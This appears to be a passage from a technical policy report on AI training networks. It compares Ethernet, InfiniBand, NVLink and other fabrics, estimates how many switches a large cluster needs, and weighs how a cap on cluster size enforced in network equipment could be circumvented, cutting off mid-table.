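Huawei makes Ascend accelerators and the networks that connect them. Its scale-up protocol, UnifiedBus, connected 384 accelerators in the 2025 CloudMatrix 384 system. In September 2025, Huawei published the specification for a newer version and announced a system of 8,192 accelerators, planned for the end of 2026. Huawei controls the firmware at both ends of these links. A rule that applied only to American vendors would not cover them, so a limit on Ascend clusters would need China's agreement.

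Huawei also sells ordinary data-center Ethernet switches. *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches* (Liang, 2026) lists it among the established competitors in that market, alongside Arista, Cisco and HPE. Because Ethernet is a common standard, these switches can also connect accelerators that Huawei doesn't make. Broadcom-based clusters, in turn, use Chinese parts. InnoLight and Eoptolink, the two companies that Patel and Nishball name as transceiver suppliers for those clusters, are both Chinese. No single government has authority over every part of an Ethernet fabric, which is a problem for a national rule and a reason to cover the subject in a treaty.

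### Networks with few or no packet switches

Google's torus, in which TPUs forward data for one another, has fixed links within each rack of 64 chips. Patel and Nishball report that traffic between racks goes through optical circuit switches. The 2025 Ironwood generation joins up to 9,216 chips, or 144 racks, in this way.

An optical circuit switch redirects light from one fiber to another, typically with tiny mirrors. It doesn't read packets or their addresses, so it couldn't enforce a limit written for an Ethernet switch. But it determines which racks have a path to one another. If an outside body controlled the mirror settings, the switch could easily restrict a cluster to a fixed set of racks without identifying individual chips. At present, Google designs the TPUs, the links and the control software, and runs most of the sites.

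A torus also shows that a large training network can work without the equipment that most proposals would regulate. GPU owners could in principle use a similar layout, because network cards with several ports are ordinary products and a ring all-reduce requires each machine to connect to only two neighbors. The layout would handle gradient exchange better than traffic between many distant machines, and a failed link would do more damage than in a switched network. GPU clusters seldom use it for these reasons, but the drawbacks might matter less to an owner with no permitted alternative.

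| Fabric | Who makes it | Who controls the software | What the accelerator requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | NVIDIA and its licensees | NVIDIA | NVLink equipment |
| InfiniBand | Almost entirely NVIDIA | NVIDIA writes the firmware; the owner runs the subnet manager | A working network card |
| Ethernet | Many companies | The switch vendor, or the owner | A working network card |
| UALink and scale-up Ethernet | Several companies | Varies by product | Equipment that follows the same standard |
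| UnifiedBus | Huawei | Huawei | UnifiedBus equipment |
| TPU torus | Google | Google | Google's links |

None of these requirements concerns cluster size. When an accelerator needs particular equipment, it is because its ports use a particular protocol, and any switch that supports that protocol and doesn't cap cluster size would work.

### Who supplies the market

Ethernet has quickly overtaken InfiniBand in AI clusters. IEEE ComSoc's *Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* (2026) reports that InfiniBand had about 80 percent of the whole data-center switch market in 2023, though that figure is plausible only for AI clusters. In 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group, Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI were all adopting it. Dell'Oro attributes part of the change to shortages, which made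 buyers want more than one supplier. Their reasons were commercial, but the result is a market in which a governed product has substitutes.

Celestica and NVIDIA together had half of the 2025 Ethernet sales in AI clusters, with Arista third. If the two leaders were about equal, NVIDIA had roughly 17 percent of all AI-cluster switch sales through Ethernet and close to a third through InfiniBand. With NVIDIA's cooperation, a limit would then have covered a little under half of new sales. The order was similar in the second quarter of 2026, when Dell'Oro Group ranked Celestica first, NVIDIA close behind, Arista third and Cisco fourth. Cisco gained the most share. It reported $9.3 billion in AI orders from the largest cloud companies, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*.

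Another market research firm, IDC, counts all data-center Ethernet switches, including those outside AI clusters. Liang reports that, by IDC's count, NVIDIA became the largest supplier by revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

The market is more concentrated among chip designers than among switch makers. Celestica's switches for AI clusters mostly use Broadcom chips, and Arista is also a major Broadcom customer. An agreement with Broadcom and NVIDIA would therefore cover most new equipment for American AI clusters. Cisco, Marvell and Huawei would still have their own chips and would gain customers if buyers disliked the cap.

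### How many switches a replacement needs

A large cluster needs relatively few switches, and the number depends on how many ports each one has. In a two-layer network with full bandwidth, where every switch has *k* ports, each bottom switch uses half its ports for accelerators and half for connections to the top layer. Each top switch can connect to *k* bottom switches, so the network has *k* bottom switches with *k*/2 accelerators each, or *k*²/2 accelerators in total. It also needs *k*/2 top switches, which brings the total to 3*k*/2 switches, or 3/*k* per accelerator.

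A third layer raises the maximum to *k*³/4 accelerators. It also raises the number of switches per accelerator to 5/*k*, because each accelerator now uses five switch ports instead of the three it uses in a two-layer network. These port counts are the same for any size of switch.

The table applies these formulas to 16,384 accelerators, the number Meta used for Llama 3, with one network connection each.

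| Ports per switch | Example | Maximum with two layers | Maximum with three layers | Switches for 16,384 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | NVIDIA Quantum-2 InfiniBand at 400 Gb/s | 2,048 | 65,536 | 1,280, in three layers |
| 128 | Broadcom Tomahawk 5 at 400 Gb/s | 8,192 | 524,288 | 640, in three layers |
| 144 | NVIDIA Quantum-X800 InfiniBand at 800 Gb/s | 10,368 | 746,496 | 569, in three layers |
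| 256 | Broadcom Tomahawk 6 at 400 Gb/s | 32,768 | 4,194,304 | 192, in two layers |

The Tomahawk 6 figure is so low because the chip has more ports, which reduces the number of switches in each layer and makes the third layer unnecessary. A network that took 1,280 of the InfiniBand switches common in 2024 now takes 192. The number of cables for this cluster falls much less, from about 49,000 with three layers to about 33,000 with two, counting those to the accelerators. Inspectors trying to find a replacement network might therefore do better to look for the cables.

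Published maximums differ. *Wafer-scale Computing* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) treats Quantum-2 InfiniBand and Ethernet switches of equal performance as interchangeable, and gives 100,000 GPUs as the limit for three layers. With the 64 ports of a Quantum-2 switch, the formula gives 65,536, which is also Patel and Nishball's figure. A three-layer, full-bandwidth network of 100,000 GPUs would need switches with at least 74 ports, which Ethernet already offered at the time.

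An owner who could tolerate slower links would also need to buy far fewer switches. A switch chip has a fixed total capacity, which the designer can divide into fewer fast ports or more slow ones. Tomahawk 6 could serve 128 ports at 800 Gb/s, which would put it in the table's second row, with 640 switches for the same cluster. At 200 Gb/s it could serve 512 ports, and the cluster would need only 96 switches.

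Most owners pay for less than full bandwidth. Patel and Nishball say that nobody builds a very large GPU cluster with full bandwidth throughout, because the optics cost too much. Meta's sevenfold reduction in bandwidth between pods is typical. A replacement network might also have only one connection for each eight-GPU server, instead of one for each GPU. A 16,384-GPU cluster would then have 2,048 endpoints, which 24 Tomahawk 6 switches could join at 400 Gb/s. Each GPU would have an eighth of the usual bandwidth, so this is attractive only if training can run with that much less.

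### Equipment already installed

A rule on new switches would leave the old ones in place. Nobody appears to publish a count of switches in AI clusters, but recent sales suggest the scale. According to Morgan, buyers spent just over $10 billion on data-center Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Not all of these switches were for AI, and higher component prices accounted for some of the increase.

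Port numbers are easier to relate to clusters. Shipments of 1.6 Tb/s ports, the newest speed, passed one million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese technology news service DIGITIMES. A three-layer network uses five ports per accelerator, so a million ports could connect 200,000 accelerators at full speed, or 800,000 if each port were split into four 400 Gb/s connections. The real number is lower because some of the ports went into scale-up networks. But this count excludes slower ports, and switches with 800 Gb/s ports made up the vast majority of AI-cluster shipments in the first half of the year.

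Upgrades also free up usable equipment. InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and Dell'Oro Group believes that a significant part of the demand came from owners upgrading existing clusters. The switches they removed would often still work at 400 Gb/s, the speed many H100 clusters use for training. A full-bandwidth cluster of 100,000 H100s contains about 3,900 128-port switches, enough to build six networks that each connect 16,384 accelerators.

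Supply is tighter for new equipment. In its report on the second quarter of 2026, Dell'Oro Group expected shortages to hold back the market for at least another one to two years. During that time, an owner who needed hundreds of new switches might have to wait, and a vendor would more easily notice a large order from an unfamiliar buyer. The shortage is less of an obstacle for companies that already have large fleets, and these companies are the most likely to reach a cap on cluster size.

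Vendors could try to bring installed switches under a limit with a firmware update. But owners decide when to install firmware on their own equipment, and many Ethernet switches run an operating system that the vendor didn't write. An update would reach only the owners who cooperated. To cover the rest, a government would have to require owners to register or replace switches already in service, including those in data centers that have never trained a model.

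## How much training speed does Ethernet give up against InfiniBand?

A well-tuned Ethernet network gives up very little training speed. In published training tests with links of the same speed, Ethernet and InfiniBand finished within about 1 percent of each other, and OpenAI trains its most advanced models on Ethernet. Ethernet with ordinary settings can be much slower, and in one test it summed gradients at about half the possible speed. The main drawback of replacing a governed InfiniBand fabric with Ethernet would therefore be the engineering work.

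### Why Ethernet can be slower

InfiniBand and Ethernet handle full switches differently. On InfiniBand, a device sends data only after the next device has signaled that it has room, so congestion almost never causes packet loss. A standard Ethernet switch drops packets when its buffers fill up, and the sender has to transmit them again. This works well for web pages and email but badly for RoCE. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (2023) explains that RoCE inherited its design from InfiniBand and runs best on a network that delivers every packet in order. In the traditional design, if one packet is missing, the sender resends it and everything after it. Losing an acknowledgment can be worse, because the sender may wait for milliseconds before it tries again.

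Congestion in a training cluster has two main causes. One is incast, in which several machines send to the same receiver at once and exceed the capacity of its link. The other is uneven use of the paths between switches. A large Ethernet network has many equally short paths between two machines, and a switch usually chooses one by applying a fixed formula, called a hash, to the addresses and port numbers in each packet. This method is called equal-cost multipath routing (ECMP). All packets in one transfer, or flow, have the same hash result and so take the same path, which keeps them in order.

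ECMP works well with thousands of small flows because they spread roughly evenly across the links. Training produces a few very large flows, each of which can fill a link. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of only four connections per GPU for all-reduce traffic in jobs with 128 GPUs. If 16 large flows each choose one of 16 links at random, the chance that no two share a link is about one in 880,000. Two large flows on the same link each get half its speed, possibly for the whole transfer.

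Because training is synchronized, one slow transfer can hold up thousands of accelerators. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on tail latency, the delay of the slowest transfers. For example, if each transfer has a one in 10,000 chance of a long delay, a round with 10,000 transfers has a 63 percent chance of at least one long delay. Most rounds could therefore be slow even if the average transfer is fast.

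### Preventing loss and congestion

The first remedy was to make Ethernet lossless, like InfiniBand. With priority flow control (PFC), a switch whose buffer is nearly full sends a pause message to the device sending it data, which holds the data until the switch has room. However, the pause stops a whole class of traffic, including flows to machines that aren't busy. The paused device may then fill up too and pause the devices that send to it, which spreads the congestion.

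Araujo and colleagues reproduced the problem with 16 servers. Seven of them sent data to one receiver, while a separate flow went to an idle machine in the same rack. With PFC alone, the separate flow slowed almost to the speed of the seven congested flows.

Congestion control is meant to slow the senders before a switch has to pause them. The usual scheme for RoCE is DCQCN. When a queue in a switch grows too long, the switch marks some of the packets passing through it. When a marked packet arrives, the receiver's network card notifies the sender's card, which reduces its speed and later raises it again. In the 16-server test, the separate flow was still about 25 percent slower with DCQCN when it used a single connection. With eight connections the average loss was smaller, but the flow sometimes lost 75 percent of its speed for a full second.

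DCQCN is also hard to tune. Gangidi and colleagues found that stricter thresholds slowed an all-reduce on 32 GPUs by about 5 percent. Looser settings made another operation up to 3 percent faster, but the congestion measures they were meant to improve became two to three times worse. When Meta moved to 400 Gb/s, new firmware introduced bugs, and the company turned DCQCN off.

Meta controlled congestion through its communication software instead. A sender waits for a "clear to send" message from the receiver, and the software limits how much data can be in transit at once. Gangidi and colleagues tested this with 16 machines sending to one. With a simple traffic generator, congestion paused the senders' network cards 10 percent of the time. The communication software moved the same amount of data without any pauses.

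Studies disagree on how much the choice of congestion control matters. *Impact of RoCE Congestion Control Policies on Distributed Training of DNNs* (2022) found that the schemes proposed by then had little effect on overall training performance. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated inference and found that RoCE was 24 to 36 percent slower with DCQCN than with a newer scheme, HPCC. When both networks used HPCC, RoCE and InfiniBand were within 3 percent of each other.

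The difference may come from the workloads. The 2026 simulation used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the model. This requires all-to-all communication, where every accelerator sends different data to many others, which makes congestion more likely than when accelerators communicate in a ring. The simulation suggests that Ethernet's disadvantage comes more from poor congestion control than from Ethernet itself, but it is only indirect evidence about training.

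### Spreading traffic over many paths

Meta tried several ways of spreading its traffic. At first it assigned fixed paths according to each packet's destination. This worked when one job filled every rack, but when a job used only some of the servers in a rack, traffic congested a few links and training slowed by more than 30 percent. As a stopgap, Meta doubled the bandwidth from the bottom switches to the next layer. In a two-layer network, doubling these links raises the switch ports needed per accelerator from three to five.

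A cheaper solution was to split each transfer over several connections and have the switches include the connection number in their hash. Gangidi and colleagues report that this improved all-reduce performance by up to 40 percent over plain ECMP. A central controller that regularly recalculated the paths was another 5 to 10 percent faster in a test on 128 GPUs, but it performed worse when several links failed at once, and Meta considered it too complex for its largest clusters. For Llama 3, Meta used 16 connections between each pair of communicating GPUs.

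Packet spraying sends the packets of a single transfer over many paths. The packets then arrive out of order, which ordinary RoCE can't handle. According to *RDMACell* (2026), the receiving card treats reordering as packet loss and triggers a retransmission.

Newer protocols solve this by putting the final memory address in every packet, so the receiving card can store each one as it arrives. The card also reports which packets are missing, and the sender resends only those. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Ultra Ethernet standard supports spraying without requiring a lossless network.

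OpenAI developed a related protocol, Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. MRC extends RoCE and works as follows:

1. The sending card selects a set of paths, typically 128 to 256, and uses a different one for each packet.
2. If a switch marks a packet because of congestion, the card temporarily avoids that path.
3. If a packet disappears, the card immediately stops using the path and resends the packet over another.
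4. The card sends small test packets over the abandoned path and returns to it if enough of them get through.

MRC turns PFC off, so a full switch will drop some data. With an optional feature called packet trimming, the switch forwards only a packet's header, so the receiver can request the missing data immediately.

Araujo and colleagues compared MRC with ordinary RoCE on 64 AMD GPUs with 400 Gb/s cards. In a large all-reduce, RoCE with one connection per transfer generally reached only half the possible speed. Using more connections helped, although going beyond eight added little, and MRC was still faster than RoCE with 16 connections. When one packet in 1,000 was lost at random, large transfers with MRC slowed only slightly. When one in 100 was lost, RoCE was almost unusable and MRC reached about a third of the intended speed. The researchers work for companies that developed MRC, but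 they gave RoCE its usual configuration and tested both on the same GPUs, cards and switches, with the same total bandwidth.

Meta (2026) developed its own multipath protocol, MetaRoCE, which kept about 86 percent of its throughput on a 64-node AMD cluster when one packet in 100 was lost. Meta's test and the MRC test aren't directly comparable, but both show that endpoints no longer need a nearly perfect network.

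Software can also reduce traffic on the busiest links. Meta's job scheduler uses a map of the cluster to divide each job so that as little traffic as possible passes between groups of racks. This matters most where the owner has saved money on the top layer of switches, as Meta did. It also helps on InfiniBand, so it doesn't by itself close the speed gap between the two networks.

### Side-by-side measurements

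Meta's Llama 3 clusters are the best-known comparison from before 2025. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on RoCE, which runs over Ethernet, and smaller models in the family on InfiniBand, both with 400 Gb/s links. It reported tuning both networks to perform equally well for these large training jobs. The RoCE cluster's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 38 to 43 percent is normal for H100s. Meta's report is credible because it has experience running such clusters, but it wasn't a controlled test, since Meta didn't publish a speed for the same model on both networks.

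Elice Cloud, a cloud company that sells access to both kinds of network, published a more detailed comparison. It ran the same communication tests on both, using up to 96 GPUs per cluster and the same model of network card, link speed and software. The table shows its results for 96 GPUs. All-gather collects pieces of data from every accelerator and gives each accelerator the full set.

| Operation | Message size | InfiniBand | RoCE | RoCE compared with InfiniBand |
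|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 8 MB | 63 GB/s | 50 GB/s | −21% |
| All-reduce | 128 MB | 181 GB/s | 171 GB/s | −6% |
| All-reduce | 1 GB | 297 GB/s | 303 GB/s | +2% |
| All-reduce | 8 GB | 359 GB/s | 369 GB/s | +3% |
| All-gather | 8 GB | 317 GB/s | 368 GB/s | +16% |
| All-to-all | 8 GB | 52 GB/s | 49 GB/s | −5% |

InfiniBand's advantage on small messages comes largely from its shorter delays. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives InfiniBand delays of 2.8 and 3.7 microseconds for a 64-byte message and describes RoCE as slower. Araujo and colleagues measured 5.1 to 6.5 microseconds with MRC, on different equipment. If Ethernet added three microseconds to each of the 254 rounds in a ring all-reduce across 128 accelerators, the operation would take about 0.8 milliseconds longer. That would more than triple the time for an exchange of 8 MB of gradients, which takes about 0.3 milliseconds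 at 400 Gb/s. But it would add only 0.3 percent to a 13 GB exchange, as in Meta's Llama 3 run, which takes about a quarter of a second.

All the GPUs in Elice Cloud's Ethernet cluster connected to one very large switch, an advantage that a larger cluster would lack. The InfiniBand cluster needed two layers of switches, and Elice Cloud thinks this difference probably explains Ethernet's 16 percent lead in all-gather. The single switch also avoided most of the path collisions that slow Ethernet in larger networks. In a further test of RoCE alone, all-reduce speed fell by about 13 percent between 128 and 240 GPUs. The results are good evidence that RoCE can use the links as fully as InfiniBand, but they don't establish that it will do so in a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

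Two other tests measured complete training steps or runs. Fairfield's *Ethernet for AI Networking* compared the networks on 16 H100s at WWT, a company that designs and installs computer systems. NVLink was turned off to force more traffic onto the network. Training the language model BERT took 3 hours, 1 minute and 6 seconds on Ethernet and 85 seconds longer on InfiniBand, a difference of 0.8 percent. But in a later Ethernet test, turning NVLink back on changed the time by only five seconds. The job evidently put little load on the network, so almost any two fast networks would have produced similar times.

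The test company Tolly tested a more demanding model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, on 64 GPUs. Each training step took 17.69 seconds on RoCE switches from the Chinese vendor H3C and 17.72 seconds on InfiniBand. This counts as vendor evidence because Tolly's report presents H3C's products as an alternative to InfiniBand.

IBM's results on older equipment also suggest that Ethernet gives up little speed. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model with 13 billion parameters on 256 A100 GPUs connected by RoCE. Each GPU performed 140 trillion useful operations per second, compared with 135 to 142 trillion in published results for models of similar size on InfiniBand. The models and software weren't identical, so this comparison could miss a gap of a few percent.

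Small tests are more informative than their size suggests. Even in a job with tens of thousands of GPUs, the largest group that performs one operation together has only hundreds of GPUs, according to Gangidi and colleagues. However, a small test doesn't include hundreds of such groups competing for the same links.

Some vendors' claims are weaker still. DriveNets, which sells Ethernet fabrics, measured its product on a customer's 512-GPU cluster and compared the results with public benchmarks from other systems, so differences in servers, software or layout could account for any advantage. NVIDIA markets its Spectrum-X Ethernet as the most advanced AI networking technology available, although it also sells InfiniBand and so has less reason than its competitors to exaggerate the case for Ethernet.

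### Ordinary Ethernet and TCP

The gap between good and ordinary Ethernet is larger than the gap between good Ethernet and InfiniBand. Gangidi and colleagues more than doubled RoCE's communication speed in many cases by tuning the network and the communication software together. In a second report on H3C's switches, Tolly compared standard ECMP with a design that schedules traffic through the whole fabric. The scheduled design averaged 37.5 GB/s in an all-to-all test, compared with 29.7 GB/s for ECMP.

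An owner could also use TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, instead of RoCE. TCP tolerates packet loss and works on almost any network, but it lacks RDMA's direct access to memory. Gershon and colleagues measured all-reduce speed on 1,024 GPUs. For 8 MB messages, TCP delivered 0.2 GB/s and RoCE with direct access to GPU memory delivered 2 GB/s. For messages of 500 MB or more, TCP leveled off at about 6 GB/s, while RoCE with direct access reached 20 to 30 GB/s.

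These measurements cover only communication, and training slows down by less. If accelerators spend a share *w* of each step waiting for the network, and a replacement delivers a fraction *b* of the original bandwidth, the step lengthens by *w*(1/*b* − 1) of its original length. The table applies this formula to a training run that spends 10 percent of its time waiting for the network.

| Network | Evidence | Bandwidth | Increase in step time |
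|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned RoCE | Elice Cloud, all-reduce of 8 GB | Equal to InfiniBand or slightly better | None |
| RoCE with standard ECMP | Tolly, all-to-all | 79% of scheduled Ethernet | About 3% |
| RoCE with one connection per transfer | Araujo and colleagues, large all-reduce | About half of what is possible | About 10% |
| TCP | Gershon and colleagues, large all-reduce | A fifth to a third of RoCE with direct access | 20% to 40% |

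The estimates for the slower networks are probably too low, because much communication normally runs in the background while the accelerators compute, and on a slow enough network it would no longer finish in time. Even so, a limit that forced evaders onto TCP would slow their training without preventing it. A 40 percent increase in training time would lengthen a 90-day run to 126 days, which a determined owner might accept.

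### The largest Ethernet clusters

By 2026, the largest training runs gave stronger evidence than any small test. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that all its largest clusters of NVIDIA GB200 chips use Ethernet with MRC. They include a site in Abilene, Texas, built with Oracle, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. Araujo and colleagues describe training jobs on 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs, three to almost five times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

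In a communication test at this scale, 42,000 GPUs each exchanged data with a neighbor at up to 92 GB/s, out of a theoretical 100 GB/s. The test used an easy pattern, similar to one round of a ring, and there was no InfiniBand cluster of the same size for comparison. OpenAI's choice of network is stronger evidence, because the company would have little reason to put its most expensive training runs on Ethernet if it expected a serious loss of speed.

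Other large companies have also chosen Ethernet. Meta reports clusters with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, some spread over several data centers and regions. Araujo and colleagues cite Alibaba's HPN design, which connects up to 15,000 GPUs with two layers of Ethernet switches. Elice Cloud lists ByteDance's MegaScale system among the large Ethernet deployments. These examples leave little doubt that Ethernet is suitable for training at this scale.

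Packet spraying has also made these networks easier to build from ordinary switches. OpenAI splits each 800 Gb/s connection into as many as eight slower links, each to a separate parallel network. Each switch then has enough ports that two layers of switches can connect about 131,000 GPUs at full bandwidth, with two-thirds of the optical parts that three layers would need. A conventional protocol would make poor use of this design because it would confine each flow to one of the slower links.

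Ultra Ethernet and MetaRoCE require only two common features from a switch, equal-cost multipath routing (ECMP) and the marking of packets during congestion. The network card now chooses paths and recovers lost data. A switch that enforces a limit would therefore be easier to replace without losing speed, and the card would become a more important place to enforce one.

### The cost of running the network

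Moving a cluster to RoCE can take a lot of work. Gershon and colleagues report that IBM's upgrade followed several years of research and required changes to almost every part of its cloud system, from server firmware to the network. Some of the difficulty arose because the cluster was part of a public cloud and ran its jobs in virtual machines, so the owner of a dedicated cluster would have less to change. When IBM built a dedicated H100 cluster, it chose InfiniBand, which it had found simpler to deploy and manage. NVIDIA supplied monitoring software for InfiniBand, whereas IBM had to develop its own for the earlier Ethernet cluster.

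Fairfield is more optimistic and suggests that a network team can learn RoCE in weeks. That seems reasonable for a small cluster with a standard configuration, but faults were harder to find at Meta's scale. In one case, a new version of the switch software increased delays without changing any of the congestion measures Meta monitored, and the engineers needed the vendor's help to explain the delays. In another, switches dropped data because their software contained an outdated assumption about the size of a buffer. The bug appeared only after Meta had installed faster GPUs and more aggressive network firmware, and only during a job with bursts of heavy traffic.

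Preparing an Ethernet network for training could easily cost more than its lower speed does. A 3 percent slowdown adds less than three days to a 90-day training run, while the first weeks of tuning may leave expensive accelerators partly idle. A company that already runs large Ethernet clusters would avoid most of the preparation cost because it has the staff and tools.

Little training time is lost to network failures. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. Switches and cables caused 35 of them and network cards caused seven, while faulty GPUs and their memory caused far more. Meta still spent over 90 percent of the time on useful training, so the 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones, took less than 17 minutes each on average. If a less reliable network had doubled the number of network failures, the additional 42 would have taken less than 12 hours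 at that average, or about 1 percent of the period.

MRC reduces this slowdown further. In conventional networks, OpenAI often lost a whole training job when one link failed, and the network could take tens of seconds to find new routes. With MRC, links between switches failed several times a minute during one large job without a measurable effect on training. In a 50,000-GPU job, a faulty optical part repeatedly disconnected four links, and the job slowed by about 25 percent for a minute before recovering (Araujo et al.). Some failures still break a GPU's connections, such as the loss of the optical part on its network card.

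OpenAI also needs fewer people to run the network. Its engineers can repair most links while a job is using the network, and during a 75,000-GPU job they restarted four switches without coordinating with the training team. This reduction in work depends on recent network cards. Araujo and colleagues list versions of MRC for NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, two AMD cards and Broadcom's Thor Ultra, but not for the ConnectX-7 cards common in H100 servers. The owner of a cluster with ConnectX-7 cards would have to buy new ones or do the tuning that ordinary RoCE requires.

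## What does training lose with less bandwidth or without NVLink?

A large training run loses little speed when the links between servers are four times slower, but it can lose far more without NVLink. By a simple estimate, Meta's largest Llama 3 run would have taken at most about a quarter longer with 100 Gb/s per accelerator instead of 400 Gb/s, and about two-thirds longer without NVLink, even at 400 Gb/s. A limit in scale-out switches doesn't affect NVLink, so an owner who replaced those switches would keep the links that are hardest to do without. The main exception to the small loss from slower links between servers is mixture-of-experts models, which can send much more data over them.

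### Estimating the length of a step

A training step needs some time for computation, *C*, and some time for communication, *N*. If the accelerators can do both at once, the step takes as long as the slower of the two. If they have to stop computing whenever they communicate, it takes the sum. The step time *T* therefore lies between two bounds:

max(*C*, *N*) ≤ *T* ≤ *C* + *N*

In most runs, only part of the gradient exchange overlaps with computation. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so the accelerators can exchange that layer's gradients while they compute the earlier ones. The first layer's gradients are ready only at the end, when no computation is left to overlap with their exchange.

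*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives almost all the figures needed to apply this to a real run. Each of Meta's 128 copies of the model processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or 16.8 million tokens in total. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per step. At the 400 trillion operations per second that the paper reports for each accelerator, a step took 6.2 seconds.

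With two-byte gradients, each accelerator holds 1/128 of 810 GB, or 6.3 GB, and sends almost twice that, 12.6 GB, in the ring all-reduce.

Meta's own method, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), sent more data. It divides the gradients and other values stored for training among the copies of the model. The accelerators sum the gradients, and each keeps the total for one slice of the model. Each then updates the parameters in its slice and sends them to the others. Meta used four bytes per gradient value. If each parameter took two bytes, every accelerator sent about 19 GB per step.

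The table gives the communication time and the range of possible step times for both amounts, with 6.2 seconds as the computation time.

| Link per accelerator | Sending 12.6 GB | Step time | Sending 19 GB | Step time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.25 s | 6.2–6.5 s | 0.4 s | 6.2–6.6 s |
| 100 Gb/s | 1 s | 6.2–7.2 s | 1.5 s | 6.2–7.7 s |
| 25 Gb/s | 4 s | 6.2–10.2 s | 6 s | 6.2–12.2 s |
| 10 Gb/s | 10 s | 10–16 s | 15 s | 15–21 s |
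| 1 Gb/s | 100 s | 100–106 s | 150 s | 150–156 s |

With perfect overlap, the run would keep its full speed down to about 24 Gb/s with Meta's method, or 16 Gb/s with two-byte gradients. Below those bandwidths, communication limits the speed, so halving the bandwidth roughly doubles the step time. The upper ends of the ranges are slightly too high because the measured 6.2 seconds already includes some waiting for the original network.

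Other simplifications make the estimate too optimistic. It assumes that links run at their rated speed, which they rarely do. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) attributes the shortfall to message size, the number of participants and the time they spend waiting for one another. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, assumes 40 GB/s from a card rated at 50 GB/s (400 Gb/s). At that ratio, every communication time in the table would be a quarter longer.

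The table also leaves out pipeline traffic. If the eight accelerators in a server share the sending, each sends about 1 GB per step for every separate group of layers it holds. Meta's schedule gave each accelerator several groups, and with eight groups the total would be almost 9 GB. Sending that would take about 0.7 seconds at 100 Gb/s. Most of it can happen during computation, so it would add little time at that speed, but the delay would matter at 10 Gb/s.

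### Moving tensor-parallel traffic off NVLink

Most of the data that Meta's accelerators exchanged was for tensor parallelism and never left the server. For one sequence, each all-reduce covers 8,192 tokens with 16,384 two-byte values per token, or 268 MB. With four all-reduces per layer, about eight layers per accelerator and 16 sequences, each accelerator takes part in about 500 all-reduces per step. In a ring of eight accelerators, each one sends 237 GB per step, 19 times as much as the 12.6 GB of gradients.

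*Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses a bandwidth of 450 GB/s in one direction for an H100's NVLink. Transferring the 237 GB at that rate takes about 0.5 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds over a 400 Gb/s network card.

The timing makes this worse because an accelerator has little other work to do while it waits for a combined result. Meta's accelerators needed an all-reduce about every 12 milliseconds. Each one takes about 1 millisecond over NVLink and would take more than 9 over the network card. If none of this communication overlapped with computation, the training step would grow from 6.2 to 10.4 seconds, an increase of 68 percent. At 100 Gb/s, the step would take about 25 seconds.

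A larger batch also helps less with tensor-parallel traffic than with gradient traffic. Accelerators exchange gradients once per step, however many tokens the step contains, so doubling the batch halves the gradient traffic per token. Tensor-parallel traffic grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the amount per token stays the same.

A 68 percent increase in training time would turn a 90-day run into one of about 150 days. Patel and Nishball suggest that NVLink may be the only network fast enough for tensor parallelism, which is true only if the run has to be efficient. The slowdown is this moderate partly because the model is so large. A layer's computation grows with the square of its width, but its traffic grows only in proportion to the width, so a smaller model with narrower layers would do less computation for each byte exchanged and slow down more.

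Accelerators without NVLink can also exchange data inside the server over PCIe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 32 to 64 GB/s for this path, similar to a 400 Gb/s network card. It estimates that eight-way tensor parallelism runs 10 to 30 times slower on such servers, and advises against going beyond two-way there. The slowdown estimate is a rule of thumb for communication, so a whole training step would slow down by much less.

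Tensor-parallel groups can also extend beyond the GPUs that NVLink connects. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) simulated this with H100 servers of eight GPUs each, starting with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 GPUs and then increasing the model size, cluster size and degree of tensor parallelism together. The running time barely changed with a fast InfiniBand network between the servers, but communication time grew rapidly with a slow one. Once the network was fast enough, extra bandwidth brought less and less benefit, which fits the estimate for Llama 3.

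### Dividing the model differently

An owner without NVLink could divide the model among accelerators differently than Meta did. For a given model, batch and cluster, the tensor-parallel traffic per accelerator is proportional to *t* − 1, where *t* is the number of accelerators that share each layer. Going from eight-way to two-way tensor parallelism therefore reduces this traffic to a seventh.

The model still has to fit in memory, so the owner would need more pipeline stages, which cause more idle time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of idle time to working time as (*p* − 1)/(*vm*), where *p* is the number of accelerators in the pipeline, *v* is the number of separate layer groups on each, and *m* is the number of mini-batches.

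The next table applies this to 128 accelerators per copy with a 400 Gb/s network and no NVLink, assuming that each layer is its own group and each of the 16 sequences is its own mini-batch.

| Division of each copy | Tensor-parallel data per accelerator | Time at 400 Gb/s | Pipeline idle time | Whole step |
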